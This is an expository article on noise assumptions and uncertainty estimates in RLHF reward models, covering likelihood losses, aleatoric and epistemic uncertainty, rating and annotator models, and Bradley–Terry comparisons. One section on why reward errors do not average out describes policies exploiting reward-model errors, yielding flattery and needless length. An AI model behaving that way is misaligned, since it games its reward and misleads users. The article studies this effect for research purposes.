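# Noise assumptions and uncertainty estimates in reward models trained on preference data

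## Preference data, reward models and two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model, usually an adapted language model, takes a prompt and a response and gives a score meant to measure how good the response is. Developers fit it to preference data, which consists of judgements by people or other AI systems about which of two responses to a prompt is better, sometimes with a rating or a strength of preference. They then use its scores in place of fresh judgements to train a language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgements are noisy, both because annotators misread prompts and because they want different things from an answer. Any method of fitting a reward model therefore relies on an assumption about how judgements vary around the true reward, and any statement about how far to trust a reward depends on that assumption.

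### How developers make and use a reward model

The basic recipe, described in Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers, so that it answers questions instead of continuing the text. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model. Finally, they have the language model, now called the "policy", generate responses to more prompts, score each response with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this recipe, used about 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. Recipes now have more steps, and where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers often train on the result of that check instead.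 They still use reward models for qualities such as tone or clarity, which no program can verify.

Annotators produce preference data by rating a single response, say 4 out of 5, or by comparing two. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert contrasts a five-point comparison scale, which has a tie in the middle, with the eight-point scale used for early Claude models, which has no tie and so makes annotators favor one response. In practice, almost everyone reduces the comparisons to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response before training, which discards how strong each preference was.

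A reward model is usually a language model with a linear layer on top that turns the network's internal representation of the last token into a single number, the reward. During training, the same network scores both responses to a prompt, and the loss depends only on the reward gap, the difference between their rewards.

Policy training does not simply maximise the reward. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

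where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model from which training started. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's; it is zero when the two agree. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, restate the known solution: the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Take two responses that are equally probable under the reference model, with a reward gap of 1. At $\beta = 1$ the best policy favours the higher-scoring response by about 2.7 to 1. At $\beta = 0.2$ it does so by about 148 to 1.

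### Likelihood, and the noise model inside a loss

Suppose ten annotators compare responses A and B, and seven prefer A. Assume that each annotator independently prefers A with the same unknown probability $p$. The likelihood of a value of $p$ is the probability of the collected judgements given that value, here $p^7(1-p)^3$. This is 0.00098 for $p = 0.5$, 0.00222 for $p = 0.7$, and 0.00048 for $p = 0.9$. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the value of $p$ that makes the collected judgements most probable, here 0.7.

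Products of many small numbers are awkward to compute with, so programs minimise the negative logarithm of the likelihood instead. For the same three values of $p$ it is 6.93, 6.11 and 7.65, again favouring 0.7. Divided by the number of judgements, this quantity is the binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, treats maximising the likelihood of the preferences and minimising the cross-entropy as the same operation.

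The argument also works in reverse. A loss $\ell$ that compares a judgement with a prediction can be used to define a noise model, an assumed probability distribution of the judgements given the true rewards, in which the probability of a judgement is proportional to $e^{-\ell}$. If the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one does not depend on the prediction, the negative log-likelihood of the whole dataset is the total loss plus a constant, so the reward model that minimises the loss also maximises the likelihood. A developer who fits ratings by squared error therefore implicitly assumes Gaussian noise, and one who uses the usual pairwise loss assumes logistic noise on comparisons.

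A wrong noise model can distort the uncertainty estimate even when it doesn't change the preference estimate. If seven of ten independent annotators prefer A to B, the estimated probability of preferring A is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.14. If instead two people made the ten judgements, one choosing A seven times and the other choosing B three times, the same loss and formula still give 0.7 and 0.14. The standard error is then too small, because the data contain only two independent opinions.

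### Two ways of arriving at one half

Risk analysts distinguished uncertainty due to chance (aleatoric) from uncertainty due to ignorance (epistemic) well before machine learning adopted the terms. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the proposal that the two add up to total uncertainty to work by Hora in 1996 and by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen in 2009. The standard example comes from *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019). Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail" as whether a coin will land heads or tails. Looking the word up in a dictionary removes the uncertainty about its meaning, but no dictionary can help predict the coin toss.

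In reward modelling, aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about a judgement that would remain even if one knew the true reward function. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the reward function itself, which suitable further data would reduce. Total uncertainty is the uncertainty of a prediction made now, and it includes both kinds.

A reward model can predict that response A beats response B with probability 0.5 for different reasons. In one comparison, the choice is between a terse and a chatty answer to an everyday question, and the training data contain 10,000 judgements of this kind of choice, split evenly. In another, both responses concern Icelandic tax law, and the training data contain nothing on law and nothing in Icelandic. Many reward functions fit the existing data equally well but disagree about this second pair. If, for simplicity, half of them give A a probability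 of 0.95 and the other half 0.05, their average is also 0.5.

A common way of separating the parts measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome:

$$\underbrace{H(Y)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,[\,H(Y\mid\theta)\,]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $Y$ is the judgement and $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters of the reward function. The aleatoric term averages the entropy that each plausible reward function would leave. The epistemic term, the mutual information, is whatever remains of the total. A parallel formula exists for variances. Applied to the two comparisons, with the split among annotators taken as exactly known, they give:

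| | Evenly split annotators | Icelandic tax law |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Aleatoric part | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.71 bits |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.20 |

More judgements about terse and chatty answers would only confirm the 0.5 probability, and the next annotator's choice would be just as hard to predict. On the tax question, a few labels change the prediction a lot. Bayes' rule reweights each plausible reward function in proportion to the likelihood it gives to the new label. If the first annotator prefers A, the reward functions that favour A go from 50 to 95 per cent of the weight, and the predicted probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. A second vote for A raises it to about 0.95, and almost all the remaining uncertainty is then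 aleatoric.

Further labels reduce epistemic uncertainty only if they come from the relevant region, which is why the definition includes the word *suitable*. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an extreme example. All training labels come from one region, where they are coin flips, while the label in a second region equals a hidden bit that is unrelated to the first. Labels from the first region never reduce the uncertainty about the second, but a single label from the second removes it. In a noisier version, a small fraction of the data falls in the second region, and $n$ samples reduce the uncertainty there by almost nothing unless that fraction is at least about $1/n$. Similarly, if one prompt in 100,000 concerned Icelandic tax law, the next 10,000 comparisons from the same source would probably include none. Real reward models should do somewhat better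 than Young's example suggests, because a network shares features between prompts, and comparisons on English tax questions may help with Icelandic ones. How much they help would have to be tested.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic also depends on how the problem is described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap when only one feature is measured but separate cleanly when a second is added. The evenly split annotators could be another example. Perhaps experts want the terse answer and beginners the chatty one, and a reward model with information about the reader could predict most of the votes. The choice of model class raises a similar difficulty. A reward model too simple to represent a pattern in the judgements will show leftover scatter however much data it gets. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that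 researchers disagree about whether to call this scatter aleatoric. Under the definition used here it is not, because someone who knew the true reward function would not face it.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use each of the two words for several different quantities. In the table, for example, the epistemic share in the tax case is 71 per cent by entropy and 81 per cent by variance. Their more serious objection is that researchers often read the mutual-information term as the amount by which uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, when with finite data it is only an estimate of that amount and can be a poor one. This is a reason to check which quantity a method computes before relying on its label, but the contrast between the two comparisons above still holds.

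### Uncertainty about a reward, a probability or a label

A reward model can be uncertain about the reward of a response, the probability that an annotator would prefer it to another response, or the single label that the next annotator will give. It can be uncertain about one of these without being uncertain about the others. In an example that Hüllermeier and Waegeman take from Kull and Flach, a weather forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50 per cent and still have no idea whether it will rain. Similarly, when annotators are evenly split between two responses, we can be sure of the probability without being able to predict the next label.

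Rewards can likewise be uncertain even when the preference probability is known almost exactly. The usual noise model converts the reward gap into a probability using the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. If the gap is between 5 and 7, the probability is between 0.993 and 0.999. The next label is almost certain, but the gap is still uncertain by two units, and policy training uses the reward. An error that shifts the rewards of both responses equally doesn't affect the probability, because it cancels in the gap.

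Researchers disagree about which of these is random. *RewardUQ* follows the more common convention, in which the true reward is a fixed number and chance enters only when an annotator turns a preference probability into a label. All uncertainty about a reward is then epistemic. Other work treats the reward itself as a random draw whose variance differs between responses, so the reward has aleatoric uncertainty as well. A reported reward of 1.3 ± 0.4 can therefore mean either that the data do not allow a more precise estimate or that the perceived value varies by that much from one judgement to the next. More data would reduce the ± 0.4 only in the first case.

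A reward model's predicted probabilities can be checked directly against observed frequencies. The model is well calibrated if the two agree, so that A wins about 70 per cent of the comparisons in which the model gave A a 0.7 probability of winning.

### Why errors in the reward do not average out

Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the distinction matters when one can postpone a decision or act to reduce the uncertainty. It would not matter to someone who only had to bet on the next label, because both comparisons above call for the same bet, and they report that Bayesians often argue this way. Developers can both postpone decisions and act to reduce uncertainty, and policy training gives them another reason to care about the distinction.

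If a reward model scores 100 equally good responses with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, the errors roughly cancel on average, but the highest-scoring response will have a reward about 2.5 units too high, and training makes that response more probable. The optimal policy weights responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, so when $\beta = 0.2$, an upward error of 1 multiplies a response's odds by 148, and a downward error of 1 divides them by the same amount. Training thus moves the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates, which are often unlike anything in the preference data. Hahami and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which the score from the reward model used in training increasingly diverged from the score of a stronger model that stood in for human judgement. Flattery and needless length are well-known results of the same process.

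An estimate of epistemic uncertainty could warn developers of such errors. They could then lower the reward where the estimate is high, or buy more labels there. But if the estimate mixed up the two kinds of uncertainty, they would penalise answers on which annotators are known to be evenly split and spend the labelling budget on them, even though more comparisons would not make the rewards for those answers any more certain.

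## What squared error assumes about ratings

Developers who collect ratings can train the reward model to predict them directly. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other attributes. The team then trained reward models to predict these ratings by minimising squared error. The larger model led RewardBench in June 2024 with a score of 92 per cent. This benchmark measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

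### From noise to loss

Write $y$ for a rating (no longer a response) and $\mu$ for the reward model's prediction of it. Assume that each rating equals the true reward plus an independent Gaussian error, with mean zero and the same standard deviation $s$ for every response and annotator. If the prediction is correct, the rating has the probability density

$$p(y\mid\mu)=\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\;e^{-(y-\mu)^2/(2s^2)}.$$

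The likelihood of $n$ independent ratings is the product of their densities, and its negative logarithm is a sum:

$$-\log L=\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\mu_i)^2+n\log s+\frac{n}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The last two terms do not depend on the predictions, and the factor $1/(2s^2)$ only rescales the first. The predictions that maximise the likelihood therefore also minimise the sum of squared errors, whatever the value of $s$. This means a developer can fit the rewards without knowing the noise scale, then estimate $s^2$ as the average squared error of the fitted predictions. The errors are squared because the noise is assumed to be Gaussian, and every rating has equal weight because $s$ is assumed to be constant.

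Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, with density $\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|y-\mu|/b}$, where $b$ is its scale. The same steps give a negative log-likelihood of $\frac{1}{b}\sum_i|y_i-\mu_i|+n\log 2b$, so maximum likelihood minimises absolute error. With $s=b=1$, an error of 4 points raises the negative log-likelihood by 8 under the Gaussian model and by 4 under the Laplace model, so absolute error is much less sensitive to a stray rating.

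The two losses also have different targets. Suppose that several annotators rate one response and the model must predict a single number $m$. The derivative of $\sum_i(y_i-m)^2$ is $-2\sum_i(y_i-m)$, which is zero when $m$ is the mean. The derivative of $\sum_i|y_i-m|$ is the number of ratings below $m$ minus the number above it, so the minimum is at the median. For the ratings 5, 5, 5, 1, the total squared error is 12 at $m=4$ and 16 at $m=5$, while the total absolute error is 6 at $m=4$ and 4 at $m=5$. Squared error therefore gives this response a target of 4, the same as if all four ratings were 4, while absolute error gives it a target of 5. The higher target is better if the 1 was a misclick, but if a quarter of users would hate the response, one would want the reward to reflect that.

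Data cleaning can also change the target. When the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, Wang and colleagues recruited two more annotators, then kept the three ratings closest to one another. For example, ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 1 become 5, 5 and 5, which raises the mean from 4 to 5. They also dropped the roughly 10 per cent of samples whose ratings still differed by more than two points. A model trained with squared error on this data learns to predict something closer to the majority's rating than to the average across all annotators.

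### The right mean with the wrong error bars

Suppose one response is rated 5, 5, 5, 1 and another 4, 4, 4, 4. The variances are 3 and 0, so constant noise describes the pair poorly. A Gaussian describes the first response poorly even when its variance is fitted to that response. With mean 4 and variance 3, it puts about 28 per cent of its mass above 5 and another 4 per cent below 1, where no rating can fall, and it peaks at 4, a rating nobody gave that response.

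On any bounded scale, the mean rating limits the variance. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings with mean $m$ can have a variance of at most $(5-m)(m-1)$, which is 4 in the middle of the scale, 3 at a mean of 4 and only 0.39 at a mean of 4.9. Noise can therefore have the same variance across the whole scale only if that variance is small.

Real ratings depart from the Gaussian model in both shape and spread. In the pilot phase of *IntelliAsk* (2026), annotators rated research questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding, and over 85 per cent of the ratings were 1s or 5s. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) reports a less extreme case, in which two trained annotators scored each answer on a five-point scale using a rubric and a reference answer. Their scores matched exactly for 52.2 per cent of answers, differed by one point for 30.7 per cent and differed by more for 17.1 per cent.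 By a rough calculation that ignores the ends of the scale, Gaussian noise with constant variance, if small enough to produce that much exact agreement, would put only about 3 per cent of pairs two or more points apart. Either the errors have heavy tails or some answers are much harder to rate than others.

None of this stops squared error from finding the mean. For any distribution of ratings with finite variance, and any prediction $m$,

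$$\mathbb{E}[(y-m)^2]=\mathrm{Var}(y)+(\mathbb{E}[y]-m)^2.$$

The first term does not depend on $m$, and the second is zero only when $m$ equals the mean rating. A sufficiently flexible reward model with enough data will therefore learn the conditional mean, the average rating that annotators would give each response, whether or not the noise is Gaussian. If annotators overrate long answers, that average includes the bias. Treating $s$ as constant only makes learning less efficient here, since a method that gave noisier ratings less weight would need fewer ratings overall.

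Error bars depend on the noise model much more directly than means do. If half the responses in a dataset have ratings like 5, 5, 5, 1 and half have ratings like 4, 4, 4, 4, the pooled variance is 1.5. The constant-noise formula therefore gives every four-rating average a standard error of $\sqrt{1.5/4}$, or 0.61. Using each group's own variance gives 0.87 for the contested responses and 0 for the unanimous ones. The shared error bar is too narrow for the first group and too wide for the second, although all the means are right.

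Estimating a separate variance for each response doesn't make the Gaussian error bar reliable when there are only a few ratings. Suppose three quarters of all annotators would give a response 5 and the rest would give it 1, so the true mean is 4. Four random annotators will all answer 5 with probability $0.75^4$, about 0.32. The estimated variance is then 0, and the interval contains only the estimated mean, 5. A nominal 95 per cent interval therefore misses the true mean at least about 32 per cent of the time. With hundreds of independent ratings, the average becomes nearly Gaussian and this problem shrinks, but unequal variances remain a problem as long as the formula uses a single $s$.

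### Squared error on yes-or-no labels

A label that can only be 0 or 1 is about as far from Gaussian as data can be, yet squared error works on it. Let $y$ be 1 if an annotator prefers response A and 0 otherwise, let $q$ be the true probability of a 1, and let $p$ be the prediction. The mean of $y$ is $q$, so the identity above becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-p)^2]=q(1-q)+(q-p)^2,$$

and the best prediction is $p=q$. This loss is the Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. If seven annotators in ten prefer A, the average score is 0.21 at $p=0.7$ and 0.25 at both 0.5 and 0.9. Absolute error would average $0.7-0.4p$, which is lowest at $p=1$. It recovers the majority's choice and loses the probability.

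Hahami and colleagues recommend the Brier score for reward models, arguing that it preserves annotators' confidence and improves calibration, whereas the usual pairwise loss gives preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 the same hard label. They report no experiment on this, and their argument seems to mostly support soft labels. Cross-entropy also accepts fractional targets and is also lowest when the predicted probability equals the target. The two losses do differ in how they treat confident mistakes. If the model gives A a probability of 0.99 and the annotator picks B, the Brier loss is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the cross-entropy loss is 4.6 and has no maximum. One mislabelled comparison can therefore have more influence on a model trained with cross-entropy.

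The Brier score is also an exception to the rule that a loss can be interpreted as the negative log-likelihood of a noise model. Normalising $e^{-(y-p)^2}$ over the two labels requires a factor that depends on $p$, so minimising the Brier score does not maximise the likelihood under the resulting model.

### Letting the noise scale vary

If some responses are harder to rate than others, the obvious repair is to have the network predict a noise scale as well as a mean. Replacing the constant $s$ in the Gaussian likelihood with a predicted one gives, for each rating, the heteroscedastic loss

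$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2s^2}+\log s.$$

A larger $s$ reduces the contribution of errors to the loss but increases the $\log s$ term. For a fixed $\mu$, the average loss is lowest when $s^2$ equals the average squared error, so the ratings 5, 5, 5, 1 with $\mu=4$ give $s^2=3$. With the same $\mu$, the ratings 4, 4, 4, 4 give $s=0$ and a loss of minus infinity. A large network that can reproduce individual ratings exactly may run into this throughout the training set, which is why *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) treats the problem as ill-posed without regularisation. In practice, $s$ needs at least a lower limit.

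The loss also changes how the network learns the mean. The derivative with respect to $\mu$ is $(\mu-y)/s^2$, compared with $\mu-y$ for half the squared error. For the same error, the gradient is 16 times as large when $s=0.5$ as when $s=2$. This weighting is correct if $s$ is the true noise scale, because precise ratings carry more information. But the network learns $s$ from its own errors, which are large both where annotators are noisy and where it has not yet learned the pattern. Suppose the errors at two points are 0.1 and 2, and $s$ equals the error at each. The gradients are then 10 and 0.5, so the point with the larger error has less influence on the update. With half the squared error, the gradients would be 0.1 and 2.

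Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* that training with the heteroscedastic loss can fail badly, even on a sine wave with almost no noise. A network trained with squared error reached the best fit in 100,000 updates, but with the heteroscedastic loss it still missed part of the curve after 10 million. The network first fit roughly a straight line, with a large $s$ to cover the errors. Wherever it began to follow the curve, $s$ shrank and the weight grew, so the remaining stretch counted for less and less. On a dataset of object movements, the points the network treated as noisy were the most important ones, because they captured non-trivial physical interactions.

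Their remedy multiplies each point's loss by $s^{2c}$, where $c$ is between 0 and 1 and training treats the multiplier as a constant. At $c=0$ this is the original loss. At $c=1$ the network learns the mean exactly as it would under squared error, but still estimates $s$. They found that $c=0.5$ was generally the best compromise. *CAAL* (2026), which works with atmospheric data, describes a blunter remedy that prevents the variance part of the loss from changing the mean or the features they share. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a sensible minimum standard, that a model with a variance output should predict the mean no worse than the same model without one.

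In reward models, $s$ can look like aleatoric uncertainty when part of it is ignorance. If the training data contains only a few ratings on Icelandic tax law, the model might make large errors on them, fit a large $s$, and then learn even less from those ratings. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses this Gaussian likelihood to train on the HelpSteer2 ratings. After data cleaning, those ratings never differ by more than two points of helpfulness, so a variance fitted to them cannot reflect the disputes that the cleaning removed.

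When each item has several ratings, one can instead train a model to predict their variance directly. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), this method had the lowest error of those tested, but its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the observed variance on ratings of offensiveness and hate speech. The correlation may be low partly because a variance computed from a few ratings is noisy.

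### Strict and lenient annotators

Assuming constant, independent noise also means treating annotators as interchangeable. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine one reviewer who never scores below 0.6 and another who never scores above 0.4. If they rate different items, fitting by squared error will assign the whole difference to the items. The usual correction gives annotator $i$ an offset $a_i$ and a slope $b_i$, so that the expected rating of a response with reward $r$ is $a_i+b_i r$. For two responses with rewards 3 and 4, an annotator with offset $-1$ and slope 1 gives average ratings of 2 and 3, while one with offset 1.5 and slope 0.5 gives average ratings of 3 and 3.5. When the same person rates both responses to a prompt, as in HelpSteer2, the offset cancels from the difference but the slope still scales it, so the first annotator reports an average gap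 of 1 and the second an average gap of 0.5.

*A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) fits a related model to ratings of video quality. Each viewer has an offset and a noise scale $v_i$, but no slope. Adding a constant to every video's quality and subtracting it from every offset leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the data cannot show whether the whole panel is lenient. The model therefore requires the offsets to sum to zero. Fitting alternates between estimating the viewers' parameters and the videos' quality. A video's estimated quality is the average of its ratings after subtracting each viewer's offset, with weights $1/v_i^2$. If three viewers have noise scales of 0.5, 1 and 1 and corrected ratings of 4, 3 and 3, the weights are 4, 1 and 1, and the estimate is 3.67 instead of the unweighted average of 3.33. The 95 per cent interval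 is $\pm1.96/\sqrt{4+1+1}$, or $\pm0.80$.

That interval depends on who rated the video, not on whether they agreed. As Li and colleagues point out, when every viewer rates every video, all the intervals have the same width. A response with ratings 5, 5, 5, 1 would again get the same error bar as one with ratings 4, 4, 4, 4. *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (2016) gave each piece of video content its own noise variance, so that contested material could have wider error bars. The later model, a simplification of that one, dropped this variance for speed and stability.

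These corrections can do harm. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a program chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful". One reason is that many annotators rate too few items to estimate an offset, let alone a slope. Another is that two people's scales may not be related linearly, for instance if one person's 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to another's 0.1 and 0.9. Annotators may also become stricter or more lenient as they work, or react to the item they have just seen. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) raises this objection to models that assume each annotator's severity is fixed.

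Wang and Shah prove that ratings from different people contain some information that their separate rankings do not, although many researchers have concluded that only the ranking within one person's scores is usable. In their setup, two items are assigned at random to two reviewers, one to each, and the reviewers score them on arbitrary increasing scales. A rule then picks the higher-scoring item with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the difference in scores. Whatever the scales are, this rule picks the better item more often than a coin toss would. The guarantee is weak, but no deterministic rule can match it.

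### Ratings as ordered categories

Squared error also takes for granted that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. Ordinal models drop this assumption. They suppose that the annotator perceives a continuous value, the reward $r$ plus noise, and reports the interval into which it falls. The boundaries between intervals are cut-points $\zeta_1<\zeta_2<\dots$, which the model learns from the data, and the probability of a rating of $k$ or lower is

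$$P(y\le k)=F(\zeta_k-r),$$

where $F$ is the logistic function for logistic noise or the normal distribution function for Gaussian noise. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, use this model for graded comparisons, with the reward gap in place of $r$.

Take logistic noise and cut-points at $-3$, $-1$, 1 and 3 on a five-point scale:

| Reward | Mean rating | Variance of ratings | Probability of a 5 |
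|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 4.36 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4.68 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 4.94 | 0.07 | 0.95 |

The noise in the perceived value is the same in every row, but the ratings vary less near the top because they can't exceed the highest point on the scale. Raising the reward from 1 to 3 adds about 0.9 to the mean rating, and raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.3. If the ordinal model is right, a reward model trained by squared error would learn the mean ratings correctly and so understate differences among very good responses.

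Afsharrad and colleagues show that if a model places every training example in the correct interval, fitting the rewards and cut-points has no finite solution without regularisation. Multiplying them all by the same number greater than one moves each example further inside its interval, so the likelihood keeps rising as that number grows.

A family of models from educational testing also accounts for differences between annotators. In the many-facet Rasch model, the log-odds of one category over the one below it equal the item's quality minus the rater's severity, a threshold for that step, and a term for the question asked. One extra unit of severity multiplies those odds by $e^{-1}$, about 0.37. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, take this kind of approach to human labels, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*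 (2026) fits separate Rasch models to human and AI ratings of summaries.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used the model to compare nine language models with human annotators on hate speech. Scores built from the AI ratings ranked the comments in nearly the same order as scores built from human ratings (rank correlation 0.92). But on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the fitted thresholds were out of order, which means that some intermediate answers were never the most probable choice at any level of hatefulness. The AI raters still agreed well on the violence question (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), so high agreement did not show that the scale's five points worked as five distinct levels. Across 33 models, severity also rose with general capability (correlation 0.52). A developer who changed the AI rater halfway through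 collecting a dataset could therefore shift the ratings without any change in the responses.

Even a model that treats ratings as ordered categories can fail to fit a contested response, one that gets mostly 5s, some 1s and nothing in between. If every response has the same noise scale and cut-points, a model that makes 4 nearly certain for one response needs a wide interval for 4, and it cannot then predict the contested ratings for another. It could if the contested response had its own noise scale, large enough that almost every perceived value fell beyond the first or last cut-point. But two groups of annotators with firm and opposite views would produce the same ratings, and with only one rating from each person, the data cannot distinguish high noise from a divided population.

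## What pairwise losses assume about comparisons

Comparisons avoid some problems with ratings, such as differences in annotators' strictness and unequal steps on the scale. But to learn rewards from comparisons, a developer needs a rule that turns the reward gap between two options into the probability that one is preferred, and each rule corresponds to an assumption about noise.

### From noise on each response to a probability

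Suppose an annotator perceives the values of responses A and B as $u_A=r_A+\varepsilon_A$ and $u_B=r_B+\varepsilon_B$, where $r$ is the true reward and $\varepsilon$ is a random error. The annotator prefers the response with the higher perceived value. The reward gap is $\Delta=r_A-r_B$.

In the Thurstone model, the errors are independent Gaussians with standard deviation $s$. The difference $u_A-u_B$ is then Gaussian with mean $\Delta$ and variance $2s^2$, so

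$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Setting $s=1/\sqrt2$ gives the difference a variance of 1. The loss for a comparison that A won is then $-\log\Phi(\Delta)$, known as the probit loss.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, for which $P(\varepsilon\le t)=\exp(-e^{-t})$. The probability is easiest to find by working with $v=e^{-u}$. This reverses the order, so A wins if $v_A$ is smaller than $v_B$. It also gives $v_A$ a simple distribution:

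$$P(v_A>w)=P(u_A<-\log w)=\exp(-w\,e^{r_A}).$$

This is the distribution of the waiting time for an event that occurs at the constant rate $e^{r_A}$. Likewise, $v_B$ is a waiting time with rate $e^{r_B}$, and A wins if its event happens first. Adding up over all the times $w$ at which that could happen gives

$$P(A\succ B)=\int_0^\infty e^{r_A}e^{-w e^{r_A}}\,e^{-w e^{r_B}}\,dw=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}=\sigma(\Delta),$$

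where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The negative logarithm, $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, is the usual pairwise loss.

One could assume directly that the difference between two responses' errors is logistic, without assuming Gumbel errors. This assumption can hold for every pair among three responses A, B and C. For example, independent Gumbel errors with a common scale make all three differences logistic. The difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, and the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. But as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, these two differences are not independent, because both contain the error on B.

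### Rewards in units of noise

If the Gumbel errors have scale $b$ instead of 1, the probability becomes $\sigma(\Delta/b)$, so doubling both the gap and the noise scale leaves the probability unchanged. The usual loss implicitly sets $b=1$, so the learned rewards are in units of noise. The same is true of $s$ in the probit loss.

The choice of unit matters in policy training. In the earlier example with a KL coefficient of 0.2, a learned gap of 1 gave odds of 148 to 1. Suppose the developer replaces the annotators with others whose noise scale is twice as large. The learned gap falls to 0.5 and the odds to about 12 to 1, although the responses and the KL coefficient are the same. Noisier labels may justify some extra caution, but here the caution comes from the reward's units and not from an estimate of its uncertainty.

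The loss also applies the same noise scale to every prompt. If annotators are twice as noisy on poetry as on arithmetic, the model will learn a gap half as large for poetry when the true gaps are equal. A developer could let the model learn a different scale for each prompt or response, if those scales can be estimated from the data.

The proportion of correct labels does not reveal the noise scale either. Sun and colleagues give an example in which the rewards of a language model's responses to one prompt follow a Gaussian distribution. Annotators pick the better of two random responses 67.5 per cent of the time when the variance of the rewards equals the squared noise scale, and 84.3 per cent of the time when the variance is ten times that. Low accuracy can therefore result from careless annotators or from a language model that gives much the same answer every time.

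### Variation between people or between readings

The derivation does not specify where the errors come from. In Sun and colleagues' interpretation, each response has a fixed true value and each annotator has a fixed bias towards it. A given annotator would always make the same choice, so the only randomness is in which annotator receives the comparison. If the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across the population, the share of annotators who prefer A is $\sigma(\Delta)$.

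They also give an interpretation from sport, in which a player's performance varies from game to game and the better performance wins. If performances follow Gumbel distributions, the probability that A wins is again $\sigma(\Delta)$. This interpretation suits a leaderboard on which language models compete, because a model writes a new response for each match. In preference data both texts are fixed, so how good a text seems would have to vary from one reading to the next.

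A preference probability of 0.73 can mean that 73 people in 100 firmly prefer A, or that everyone prefers A on 73 readings out of 100. With one judgement per person, the two cases produce identical data. Asking the same people again would distinguish them. People with firm preferences would give the same answer both times, while people whose answers vary independently between readings would repeat their answer about 61 per cent of the time ($0.73^2+0.27^2$).

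The source of the errors also affects whether they are independent. Under the first interpretation, the usual likelihood requires each person's biases to be unrelated from one comparison to the next. But someone who dislikes bullet points probably dislikes them in every comparison, so the errors in that person's labels are not independent.

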